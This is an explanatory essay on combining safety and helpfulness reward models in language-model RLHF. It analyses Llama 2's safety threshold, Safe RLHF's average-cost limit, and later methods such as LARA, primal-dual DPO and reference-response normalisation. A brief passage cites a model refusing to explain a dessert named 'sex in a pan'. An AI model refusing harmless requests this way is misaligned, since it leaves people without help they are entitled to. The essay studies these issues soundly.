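Suppose an untagged prompt has two responses. The first is unsafe and has a safety score of 0.14, which is below the threshold, so its reward is logit(0.14) = −1.82. The second is safe but not very useful. It passes the threshold and has a helpfulness score of 0.10, so its reward is logit(0.10) = −2.20. The unsafe response ranks higher, even though it was correctly classified as unsafe.

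Adding 1 to every helpfulness logit doesn't change the model's predictions for any comparison. But the safe response's reward becomes −1.20, which corresponds to a helpfulness score of 0.23, and it now ranks above the unsafe response. The shifted model therefore trains the policy towards the safe response, whereas the original trains it towards the unsafe one.

Whitening does not help, because Touvron and colleagues applied it after mixing the two kinds of score. It shifts and scales both responses' rewards equally, so it leaves their order unchanged. If the batch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the original rewards of −1.82 for the unsafe response and −2.20 for the safe one become −1.16 and −1.35. Adding 1 to the helpfulness logits raises the batch mean to 1 if half of the rewards are helpfulness scores. If we ignore the small change in the standard deviation, the whitened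 rewards are then −1.41 for the unsafe response and −1.10 for the safe one.

In the first case, the two whitened rewards differ by 0.19, which is a large gap for a KL penalty as small as Meta's. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the unsafe response over the safe one by e^19, or about 200 million. Meta trained for between 200 and 400 iterations and would have stopped far short of this, but the training would still have pushed the model toward the unsafe response.

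More generally, the reward of a response caught by the threshold is always below logit(0.15), or −1.73. A response that passes is sure to rank above it only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.15. Refusals can score close to that. The paper includes a refusal to help a user sell cars that don't run, with a safety score of 0.95 and a helpfulness score of 0.20, which would give it a reward of −1.39 on an untagged prompt. If the helpfulness logits were 0.35 lower, this refusal would rank below some of the unsafe responses that the threshold caught. Some refusals score below 0.15. When asked what "sex in a pan" tastes like, one version of the model refused and got 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. The low helpfulness score was appropriate, because the phrase is the name of a dessert.

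An offset in the safety model's logits shifts the effective threshold. If we add 1 to every safety logit, a response scores below 0.15 only if its old logit was below −2.73, so the threshold acts like 0.06 on the old scores. Subtracting 1 makes it act like 0.32. The auxiliary loss limits such shifts on average over the labelled data, but it can't guarantee the right zero for each prompt. Meta's threshold also doesn't carry over to other models. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a study of a small language model, used a reward model whose raw scores ran from about −10 to 3. Based on manual inspection, it set the border between harmful and harmless responses at −3, whereas Meta's threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a logit of −1.73.

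It is unknown how often the order was wrong in Llama 2's training. Human raters judged the finished models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found violation rates comparable to or lower than those of the other models tested. But these were again the kind of prompt that Meta would tag, and the threshold has no effect on tagged prompts. Touvron and colleagues also don't report a training run without the gate.

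### Do the scores mean anything for a single response?

Touvron and colleagues argue that their reward models' scores can measure single responses, even though they trained the models mainly on pairs of responses. Three annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, and the average reward-model score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety. On this basis, the paper calls the models "well calibrated" with human preferences.

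The result supports some comparisons between prompts. If each prompt had a large random offset, the offsets would outweigh the differences in quality, and the curve would be flatter and more scattered. So the per-prompt offsets were probably moderate for Meta's models.

However, the check can't detect a constant offset. If 1 is added to every helpfulness logit, the curve rises just as steadily, but the same change reversed the order of the two responses above. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter sense of calibration, in which about 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 must be correct. An average score that rises with ratings on a 7-point scale doesn't establish that. The check is even less able to justify comparing a safety score with a helpfulness score. Touvron and colleagues plotted the two models separately, on different test sets. Even if the two curves had coincided,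 a rating of 2 for safety and a rating of 2 for helpfulness would not be equally bad.

This doesn't matter for most of what Meta did with the scores. Rejection sampling compares responses to one prompt, and so does a later step in which Meta kept a rewritten response only if its safety score was higher than the original's. Meta also compared versions of the model by their mean scores on a fixed set of prompts, where each prompt's offset adds the same amount to both means. The safety gate is different because it requires a zero for the safety model and a common zero for the two models.

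Another part of the training changed the unit of the scores. Touvron and colleagues had asked annotators how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and they used the answers to add a margin m to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m).

In the larger of the two versions tested, m was 3 when the chosen response was significantly better, 2 when it was better, 1 when it was slightly better and 0 when the difference was negligible. This raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on the closest pairs.

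With the margin, the gap between two scores also no longer equals the log-odds that annotators prefer one response to the other. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, and all of them call their choice significantly better, the best-fitting gap is 2.2 points without a margin and 5.1 with a margin of 3. Touvron and colleagues found that the margin pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting them into two groups, and that a larger margin strengthened the effect. They recommended work on calibration because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of scores.

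The split has mixed effects on the gate. With fewer scores near 0.15, a small offset moves fewer responses across the threshold. But the rewards of the responses that cross change more, because the helpfulness logits that replace their safety logits are larger. The logit also stretches differences at the extremes. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the reward, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04.

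### What developers have used since

For Llama 3, Meta instead trained one reward model "covering different capabilities", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It also dropped the margin, because the benefit shrank as the data grew. Meta used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses and then trained the policy with DPO, which it found needed less compute than PPO for large models and was better at following instructions. Because this recipe uses a single score, it doesn't require the zero points of two reward models to match. Meta still compared scores between prompts when it filtered training data, treating examples in the top quarter of reward-model scores as high quality, and per-prompt offsets can distort that selection. These scores often disagreed with ratings that Meta obtained by prompting Llama 3, although offsets are only one possible reason.

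Meta researchers continued to use several reward models. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new training framework for balancing several objectives. Its abstract says that developers often set the weights of reward models by "human intuition", which does not generalise. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of this framework with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each reward model scored only its own set of prompts, so its offsets were harmless.

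Under this arrangement, the safety model never scores an unsafe answer to an ordinary prompt. Llama 2's threshold was supposed to deal with that case. Han and colleagues had a version of this problem with a third reward model, which predicted whether users would react to a response with a heart emoji. The model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety prompts to compensate. Giving this model a weight of 0.3 increased heart reactions by 28% in a test with real users, but safety and helpfulness scores fell.

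Other developers also divide the prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, with a reward model for each quality. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, separate rewards gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than a single preference reward for all prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) counts Llama 2 among the methods that combine two reward models "heuristically". Many newer rules are also heuristic, but their designers say explicitly where they set zero. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains AI search agents, gives unsafe answers to safety prompts a negative score and rewards safe answers for helpfulness. If the helpfulness scores are never negative, no unsafe final answer can outrank a safe one. *AlphaAlign* (2025) normalises the helpfulness scores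 and rewards only responses above the batch mean. A safe but mediocre response therefore gets zero rather than a negative reward that could interfere with the safety signal. Such interference is close to the reversal that Llama 2's gate allows.

Explicit points can still rank responses in a questionable order, but a reader can find the problem by comparing the scores. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a sensitive prompt earns 0.5 points and a response that complies with the request earns 1. Taken literally, this gives an unsafe response that complies 1 point and a safe refusal 0.5. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds up several safety-related rewards and weights three of them equally because equal weights did best on two tests of resistance to harmful requests.

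OpenAI's rule for GPT-5, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes it, multiplies the helpfulness score by the safety score, so a severe violation can't outrank a safe response that has any helpfulness. Well-explained refusals and safe alternatives also count toward the helpfulness score, which should leave fewer safe responses at the bottom of the helpfulness scale, where Llama 2's ranking was fragile. The ranking is less clear-cut for intermediate safety scores. A response with 0.14 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness gets about 0.14, so it outranks a fully safe response with 0.10 for helpfulness, which gets 0.10. Whether that order is right depends on how serious a violation OpenAI's graders mean by 0.14.

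## What does a cost limit mean in Safe RLHF?

The threshold in Llama 2 applied to one response at a time, while Safe RLHF limits the average cost, or harmfulness score, of everything the policy writes. A limit on an average also needs a meaningful zero, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides one by collecting safety labels as well as comparisons. This zero is better founded than most, but it is harder to say what a limit at or below it allows, because that also depends on the prompts, the unit of the cost, and how far very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

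### Where the cost model gets its zero

Annotators first labelled each response as safe or harmful. They checked it against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model C trains on the harmlessness rankings and the labels together:

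loss = −log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(x, y_l)).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe.

Here y_w is the more harmful response, the one with the higher cost, which is easy to misread because in a reward model y_w is the better response. If a harmful response costs 1 and a harmless one −1, the three terms of the loss are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.31, which add up to 0.75. Someone who took y_w in the first term to be the safe response would get 2.75. Moving the costs out to 5 and −5 lowers the loss to 0.01, because the loss does not penalize costs for being far from zero on the correct side. With the same misreading, the loss would seem to rise to 10.

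Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response y₀ that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. A harmful label then means that y was judged more harmful than y₀, an outcome with probability σ(C(x, y) − 0). y₀ needs no actual text. Because its cost is 0 on every prompt, it gives all prompts the same zero point and determines the offset that comparisons between actual responses leave open.

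The ranking term could in principle undo this by pulling scores away from where the labels put them. For a single pair, setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives

σ(C₁) + σ(C₂) = p₁ + p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of annotators who would label each response harmful. The ranking term has dropped out, because it pushes the two costs apart with equal and opposite force. So the predicted probabilities of harm are right on average for the pair, though not for each response. Suppose 90% of annotators would label each of two responses harmful, and 90% would rank the first as worse. The labels alone would put both costs at 2.2. The combined loss puts them at 3.3 and 1.6, which correspond to probabilities of 96% and 84%. That distortion is harmless, but close to the border it can change a response's side. If the shares are 60% and 55% and the ranking is again 90 to 10, the costs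 are 0.96 and −0.29, and a response that most annotators would call harmful counts as slightly safe.

The two kinds of data serve different purposes, as an ablation confirms. When Dai and colleagues used the log-odds of a safety classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less efficiently. The classifier's log-odds have a zero that separates safe from harmful responses, but the classifier isn't trained on annotators' judgements about which of two harmful responses is worse. Without the safety labels, there is no signal for adjusting the multiplier, and the method becomes a weighted sum with a fixed weight, as Dai and colleagues point out.

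### How training applies the limit

Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible responses, they settled for a limit on the average:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

Safe RLHF requires the average cost over the training prompts and the policy's own responses to be −d or lower, where d is a number the developer chooses. A positive d makes the limit stricter than a d of zero.

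To set the multiplier λ in the reward r − λC, the algorithm keeps a moving average of recent costs and applies the update

log λ_new = log λ + α λ (average cost + d),

with α a small step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%.

The paper's table of settings lists the limit −d as 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. The paper gives no reason for the change, but a limit of zero looks very lenient for the model Dai and colleagues started from. That model was Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and its responses were split almost evenly between costs above and below zero. If the harmful responses were about as far above zero as the harmless ones were below it, the average cost was near zero before any safety training, and a model that was harmful half of the time came close to meeting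 the limit.

### What the experiments found

In each round, the team generated responses with the current model, had annotators label and rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set.

On a separate evaluation set, human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. It is hard to know how much the limit contributed to these gains, because the new prompts, new annotations and stricter d were introduced together.

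The team compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights more directly by training models on r − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then judged the models against Alpaca-7B. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

This shows that the multiplier is a good way to find a weight, but it is weaker evidence that a constraint can produce policies that a weighted sum can't. If λ settles at some value and training reaches the optimum, a sum with that fixed weight would have produced the same policy. The right weight could have been between two of the seven, or the changes in λ during training could themselves have helped.

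The table shows the settings and the cost model's test accuracy in each round.

| Round | d | Weight of the penalty on squared costs | Accuracy on harmlessness rankings | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The ranking accuracy barely changes, but accuracy on labels drops by 11 points after the first round. The later cost models weren't necessarily worse, because the rounds used different data. The attack prompts were chosen to be difficult, and a safer policy probably wrote fewer blatantly harmful responses. Still, in the rounds with the stricter limit, the cost models gave about 15% of test responses a cost with the wrong sign.

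### What the limit depends on

Labels fix the offset only for the prompts that annotators worked on. For other prompts, and for new kinds of response that emerge in training, the cost model has to extrapolate where the border lies. Its errors are per-prompt offsets, so they act like a change in d equal to their average over the training prompts. Errors that cancel across prompts don't affect the limit, but errors tied to a type of prompt shift it by an amount that depends on how common that type is. If the cost model rates every response to an attack prompt 2 points too high, d is in effect 0.2 higher when such prompts make up 10% of the training set and 0.8 higher when they make up 40%.

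Even with a perfect cost model, how strict the limit is depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose d is 3, so the average cost must be −3 or lower, and 70% of the prompts are about harmless subjects such as baking, with responses that cost −5. The responses to the remaining prompts can then have an average cost of up to 1.7, which is on the harmful side of zero. If the harmless prompts make up only 20%, the others must average −2.5 or lower. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix at the start of every round, so the limit of −3 was probably not equally strict in the second and third rounds.

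A limit of zero doesn't depend on the unit of the cost, but any other limit does. If all costs double, a limit of −3 on the average cost allows what a limit of −1.5 allowed before, so the developer would have to double d to keep the same constraint.

Such changes of unit are likely. When annotators agree completely about a pair, the loss has no minimum, so the costs keep moving further apart throughout training. Dai and colleagues stopped this in the second round by adding a penalty on squared costs. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the best-fitting costs for one harmful and one harmless response are about 3.4 and −3.4 if all annotators agree. If every response had one of these two costs, limiting the average cost to −3 would allow at most 6% of responses to be harmful, while a limit of 0 would allow up to 50%.

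On a cost model without the penalty, a limit of −3 could be much more lenient. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reports average costs as low as −12.1 for one of its own policies, scored with the version 1.0 cost model that the Safe RLHF team released. If every response had a cost of either 12 or −12, a limit of −3 would let 37% of them be harmful.

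There is a further dependence on the unit that the formula for the constraint doesn't show. In their implementation, Dai and colleagues divide the training signal by 1 + λ and apply half of the usual KL coefficient β, so the policy maximises

(r − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) KL.

This keeps the size of the signal stable when λ grows. Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the penalty for moving away from the base policy, in units of helpfulness, is β(1 + λ)/2. When λ is 1, the penalty is β. If the costs double and λ falls to ½ to compensate, the penalty drops to 0.75β, and the policy can move further. So even with a limit of zero, the unit of cost can affect which of the permitted policies training picks.

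### What an average lets through

Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of −3 and 10% have a cost of 20. The average is −0.7, so the policy meets a limit of zero, even though one response in ten is near the most harmful end of the cost model's range. If we add 1 to every cost, the average becomes 0.3 and the policy fails, although its responses and their ranking by the cost model haven't changed.

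In a more extreme case, 99% of the responses cost 0.1 and 1% cost −10. The average is then just below zero, so the policy passes with nearly all of its responses on the harmful side. If no response costs less than −m, an average of at most −d guarantees only that the share of responses with a positive cost is at most 1 − d/m. With d = 0, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. With d = 3, the bound is 25% if the safest response costs −4 and 75% if it costs −12.

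Because the limit applies to average cost, a policy can give more harmful answers and still meet it by making its harmless answers more obviously harmless. Some harms are arguably worth accepting for enough benefit elsewhere, but a lower cost doesn't mean that anybody is better off. A cost of −10 instead of −3 mostly means that the cost model is more certain the response is safe, and an extremely safe response to one user doesn't undo a harmful response to another. A cost of 20 may reflect severity, since annotators ranked harmful responses against each other, but it may also reflect the model's certainty, since the labels record only whether a response was harmful.

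The danger is greatest when training directly lowers the average cost, because reducing a cost that is already far below zero lowers the average as much as an equal reduction in a dangerous one. Safe RLHF's low final rate of harmful responses, measured from human labels, suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. The average cost alone could not have shown that the rate was low.

### Limits chosen to suit the model

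Later developers have often chosen a limit by looking at the costs that their own model already has. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July, leave the language model's parameters unchanged and use the constraint only to select responses. Their method, LARA, draws 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, calculates the λ at which the average cost would just meet the limit τ, and then ranks new responses by r − λc. Only one number has to be found, and finding it is easy. The quantity to minimise over λ is

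β E_x [log E_y exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ,

with y drawn from the base policy. Its slope is τ minus the average cost of the optimal policy for that λ. Because the average cost can only fall as λ rises, a binary search finds the point where the slope is zero.

An offset in the costs shifts LARA's limit just as it shifts that of Safe RLHF, even though no training takes place.

Chittepu and colleagues set τ at −4 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and at 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size. They explain that the Llama model's average cost was already low, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. The two limits are on the same scale only if the same cost model scored both models' responses, which the paper doesn't specify. It describes training the cost model on harmfulness preferences with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, which would leave the model's zero undetermined,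 but it also says that this follows the Safe RLHF protocol, which includes safety labels.

If there were two cost models trained only on comparisons, the 4.8-point difference between the limits could come entirely from their offsets, so it doesn't show which language model was safer. If a single cost model scored both language models, the Qwen model had a much looser standard. And if zero really marks the border between harmless and harmful, about 69% of annotators would call a typical response with a cost of 0.8 harmful, so it is odd that a safety limit permits it.

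A sweep of limits for the Llama model shows how narrow the useful range was.

| Limit τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | – | Not achievable |

The responses chosen for helpfulness alone had an average cost of −3.5, so a limit of zero, the default in Safe RLHF, would have had no effect. The limits that have an effect and can still be met span little more than one point, so an offset of 1 in the cost model would be enough to make the constraint ineffective or impossible to satisfy. The average costs stay slightly below the limits because Chittepu and colleagues use a deliberately high estimate of λ.

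This evidence suggests that the limit specifies how much safer the model should become than it was at the start, so −4 means "about half a point below the starting average". That is a reasonable way to use a cost model with an unknown constant offset, as long as nobody treats −4 as an absolute standard. Half a point is also a small change, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected responses hardly depended on λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models they used for evaluation. They may be right, but a half-point change in cost could also be too small for a reader to notice.

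### A limit without a cost model?

Du and colleagues define the cost through comparisons, train on those comparisons and require the average cost to be at most zero. Their theoretical algorithm, primal-dual DPO, keeps this limit from being meaningless by separating the two places where costs enter.

The algorithm first trains one policy on helpfulness comparisons with DPO. For a given λ, it then trains a second policy on the harmlessness comparisons, using the first policy for information about helpfulness. The formula for r − λC contains a normalising constant for each prompt, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts one response's value from the other's. The algorithm doesn't need a cost model, and offsets don't matter, as with any fixed weight.

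Only the update of λ requires a zero point for cost, and that zero comes from human labels. Several annotators judge whether each response in a sample is safe. If a share p of them call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is log(p/(1 − p)), and the algorithm raises or lowers λ according to the average of these estimates. The estimate is infinite when all the annotators agree, as they often will on clear cases, so anyone who applied the formula literally would need a cap or very many annotators.

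Collecting labels throughout training is expensive, and Du and colleagues don't do it in their experiments. In one version, they fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which removes the constraint, so they don't need a zero. In the other, they start from the policy trained with λ = 2 and adjust λ for 20 training steps, using a cost model released by the Safe RLHF team and a limit of 1.495, which they set by hand.

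If the cost were the log-odds of harm, a response at the limit of 1.5 would have an 82% chance of being harmful, so the limit can't have come from the meaning of zero. Du and colleagues chose it because it gave a good balance between the two scores. Raising the limit from 1.4 to 1.5 lowered the average harmlessness score on a second cost model from 2.5 to −4.5 and raised the average helpfulness score from −12.3 to −4.3. The effect was probably this large because the policy's average cost was close to 1.5 to begin with, so the choice of limit determined whether λ went up or down in those 20 steps. A constant error of 0.1 in the cost model would have had the same effect.

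The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that adjusting λ significantly improves on the fixed λ of 2. In its ablations, however, the policy trained with a limit of 1.495 scores −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness, while one trained with a fixed λ of 3 scores 10.6 and 0.1 on the same test set with the same two scoring models. The ablations may have used different settings, but as printed, the fixed weight scores higher on both qualities, and it doesn't depend on where zero falls on the cost scale.

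Du and colleagues describe two other ways of dealing with the constraint. One-shot methods such as PeCAN calculate λ from the starting model's responses and then train once. Their guarantee assumes that the best policy under the true costs also meets the limit under the learned costs. A constant error in the learned costs can break this assumption, and nobody can check the assumption without knowing the true costs. SafeDPO doesn't use a limit. When annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the two before training. It needs to know which responses are safe but not how safe they are, so it avoids compensation between responses, but it also gives up the information about degrees of harm that a cost model provides.

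### When the zero is right and the average is wrong

Correct labels and a correct ranking don't guarantee a correct average cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies this mainly with simulated robots, where the true cost is known. In one task, for example, a robot incurs one unit of cost for every collision and should average no more than 20. The cost model is trained only on comparisons and safety labels. As in Safe RLHF, an imaginary borderline case has a learned cost of zero. Here, that case is a sequence of actions with a true cost of exactly 20.

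Suppose that 80% of a robot's attempts have a true cost of 10 and the other 20% have a true cost of 100. The average is 28, well over the limit. A cost model could classify and rank all the attempts correctly by giving the safe ones −2 and the unsafe ones 2. Its average would then be −1.2, and the robot would pass. The labels record whether an attempt went over the limit but not by how much, and the comparisons don't show this either if they only establish that 100 is worse than 10.

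Li and colleagues argue that this problem is systematic. Failures lead to further failures, so the distribution of true costs has a long upper tail, but Bradley-Terry training tends to produce a roughly symmetric one. To correct this, they add a "dead zone" of width δ to the loss, replacing log σ(C) for unsafe attempts with log σ(C − δ), which pushes the costs of those attempts higher.

They prove that this raises the costs of unsafe attempts, but not that the resulting costs are correct. In the example, the cost of the unsafe attempts would have to rise from 2 to more than 8 before the robot failed. The change also moves the border between safe and unsafe. With δ = 1, and considering the labels alone, an attempt with a cost of zero is one that 41% of annotators would call unsafe, instead of 50%. This is more cautious, but the meaning of zero now depends on δ.

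In the experiments, δ = 1 worked well. The table compares the true average costs for three navigation tasks. The third column shows the costs for an adaptation of Safe RLHF, and the last shows them for a robot trained with the true costs.

| Task | Limit | Standard cost model | Dead zone | True costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

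With the standard cost model, the robot exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, although it presumably met the limit it had learned. But it stayed within the true limit in a walking task, where the limit was 5 and the true average cost was 4.9.

As an alternative to the dead zone, Li and colleagues kept the standard cost model and tightened the limit, trying 18, 15 and 10 on the Goal task. The true cost fell, but the trade-off between cost and reward was worse than with the dead zone. They argue that changing the limit only shifts a distribution that has the wrong shape. That is correct, though for any one policy some shift would make the average right. But the shift has to change as the policy does, and calculating it requires the true costs, which nobody knows in practice. A fixed δ has a similar weakness, so Li and colleagues collect new labels during training and adjust δ until the share of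 attempts that the model scores above zero matches the share that annotators call unsafe.

Language models may have less of this problem, since one bad answer doesn't set off a chain of collisions. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average cost was nearly the same with the dead zone (−3.03) as with Safe RLHF (−2.97). The win rate for harmlessness, however, was 82.1% with the dead zone and 76.5% with Safe RLHF, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but it does show two policies with nearly the same average cost that an independent judge rated noticeably different in safety.

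### Stricter constraints

Other researchers have kept the cost model but changed the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues mention two methods that do this, both from earlier work by members of the same group. The first, HC-RLHF, requires high confidence that the average cost is below the limit, so that a policy is unlikely to pass by luck in a small sample.

For the policy whose responses have a cost of −3 in 90% of cases and 20 in the rest, the standard deviation is 6.9. With 100 test responses, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the average cost is about 0.4, so the policy fails. With 1,000 responses it is about −0.3, so the policy passes, even though a tenth of its responses are harmful. The confidence requirement guards against sampling error, but it still lets low costs on safe responses offset high costs on harmful ones. If the cost model scores every response 1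 point too low, this policy will pass with high confidence given enough responses, even though its true average cost is above the limit.

The second method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a limit on the average can miss rare but severe failures. It requires stochastic dominance, which in its basic form means that the policy's costs exceed each level no more often than those of a comparison distribution. Safe responses therefore can't compensate for unsafe ones. If the comparison distribution never goes above 5, a policy with 10% of its responses at a cost of 20 fails, however safe the others are.

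If the comparison costs come from the same cost model, a constant offset also no longer matters, because it shifts both distributions equally. Offsets that differ by prompt can still change the result when the responses to all prompts are pooled. For example, if a policy's responses to two prompts cost 0 and 3, and the comparison responses cost 3 and 1, the policy passes with pooled costs of 0 and 3 against 1 and 3. Adding 5 to every cost for the second prompt changes these to 0 and 8 against 3 and 6, and the policy fails.

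## Can a reference response or a reference distribution make scores comparable?

A comparison pooled over many prompts, like the one in RAD, removes only an offset that all the prompts share. A developer can also remove offsets that differ between prompts by comparing each response with another response to the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues do when they combine reward models.

### From a reference response to a sum of logarithms

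For each prompt and each quality, the developer chooses a reference response that counts as good enough, such as a polite refusal for harmlessness. The rule subtracts the reference's score from the score of the response y:

z_i = r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref,i).

It then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of each difference and adds up the results:

u(x, y) = Σ log σ(z_i).

The subtraction removes the offset, since b_i(x) is part of both scores. Zero now means "as good as the reference response".

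The logarithm and the sum follow from what Wang and colleagues want the trained policy to do. They call a response good on a quality if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, and they want the policy to write responses that are good on every quality. The target is

π_target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good on every quality | x, y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, a developer would get this distribution by sampling from the base policy and keeping only the responses that annotators judged good on every quality. The optimal policy of ordinary RLHF is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(u/β), which matches this distribution if the reward u is the log probability that the response is good on every quality.

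Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response beats its reference on quality i with probability σ(z_i). If the judgements are independent, the probability that it beats all its references is the product of these probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum u, so u is exactly the reward that the target requires.

The independence assumption applies to one response at a time. Helpful responses can be more harmful on average without violating it, as long as the judgements of any particular response don't influence each other. The reward models' outputs can't confirm this, because each model gives only the probability for its own quality. If a response beats its references 90% of the time on each of two qualities, the probability that it beats them on both is between 80% and 90%, and independence puts it at 81%. The possible error is larger for mediocre responses. If a response beats its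 references 50% of the time on each quality, the probability for both could be anything from 0% to 50%, and independence puts it at 25%. So a developer who adds the scores of two models that measure nearly the same quality would count it twice.

### What happens when one score doubles

Subtracting a reference score doesn't change the scale. How much this matters depends on whether the responses are above or below their references.

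In Wang and colleagues' example, two responses tie under a sum with equal weights. Response y₁ beats its references 90% of the time on each quality, while y₀ does so 45% of the time on, say, safety and 99% on helpfulness. The probabilities of being good on both qualities are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for y₁ and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for y₀, so the transformed sum favours y₁, whose probability is 1.8 times as high.

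The table shows what happens if all helpfulness scores double. It also includes a pair of responses that score below both references. Each pair of numbers gives a response's safety and helpfulness scores relative to the references. The odds are for the optimal policy with β = 1, assuming the base policy produces both responses equally often.

| Case | y₁ | y₀ | Raw sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
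| Original example | 2.2, 2.2 | −0.2, 4.6 | Tie | y₁ by 1.8 to 1 |
| Helpfulness doubled | 2.2, 4.4 | −0.2, 9.2 | y₀ by 11 to 1 | y₁ by 2.0 to 1 |
| Both below their references | −3, −3 | −5, −1 | Tie | y₁ by 1.2 to 1 |
| Both below, helpfulness doubled | −3, −6 | −5, −2 | y₀ by 7.4 to 1 | y₀ by 6.8 to 1 |

In the original example, doubling the helpfulness scores makes the raw sum strongly favour the less safe response but hardly affects the transformed sum. For the responses that fall short, the transformed sum gives nearly the same result as the raw sum and favours the less safe response.

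The difference arises because the slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which falls from 0.95 at z = −3 to 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.05 at z = 3. The curve is nearly flat far above the reference, so doubling a score from 4.6 to 9.2 adds only 0.01 to the reward. Doubling a score from −3 to −6 subtracts 2.95, because the curve is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the reference.

A response that scores exactly at the reference has a transformed score of log ½, whatever unit the original scores use. The scale of those scores therefore never affects which responses are more likely than not to count as good, but it affects the size of the penalty for a clear failure. This is a drawback in a safety model, which matters most when a response is unsafe. Disagreement among annotators shrinks the gaps between safety scores, and therefore also shrinks the penalty for a harmful response.

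### How the reference sets the trade-off

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference when they trained for harmlessness alone. A canned refusal isn't a useful standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the base policy and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the responses' scores. They estimated this percentile by training one model to predict the mean score for a prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. They assumed that the scores are normally distributed, which puts the 85th percentile about one standard deviation above the mean.

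Subtracting the reference response's score removes the offset but introduces any error in that score. If the harmlessness model scores a refusal 1 point too high on one prompt, every other response to that prompt looks 1 point more harmful than it should. The developer can at least investigate this error, because it concerns how annotators would compare a refusal with other responses.

Wang and colleagues changed the references when they combined the two qualities. They used the base policy's median score for both in best-of-n sampling, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. They added the transformed scores without weights because they saw no clear way to interpret a weight, and adjusted the balance through the references instead. The score for a quality with a lower reference reaches the flat part of the curve sooner, so training concentrates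 on the other quality.

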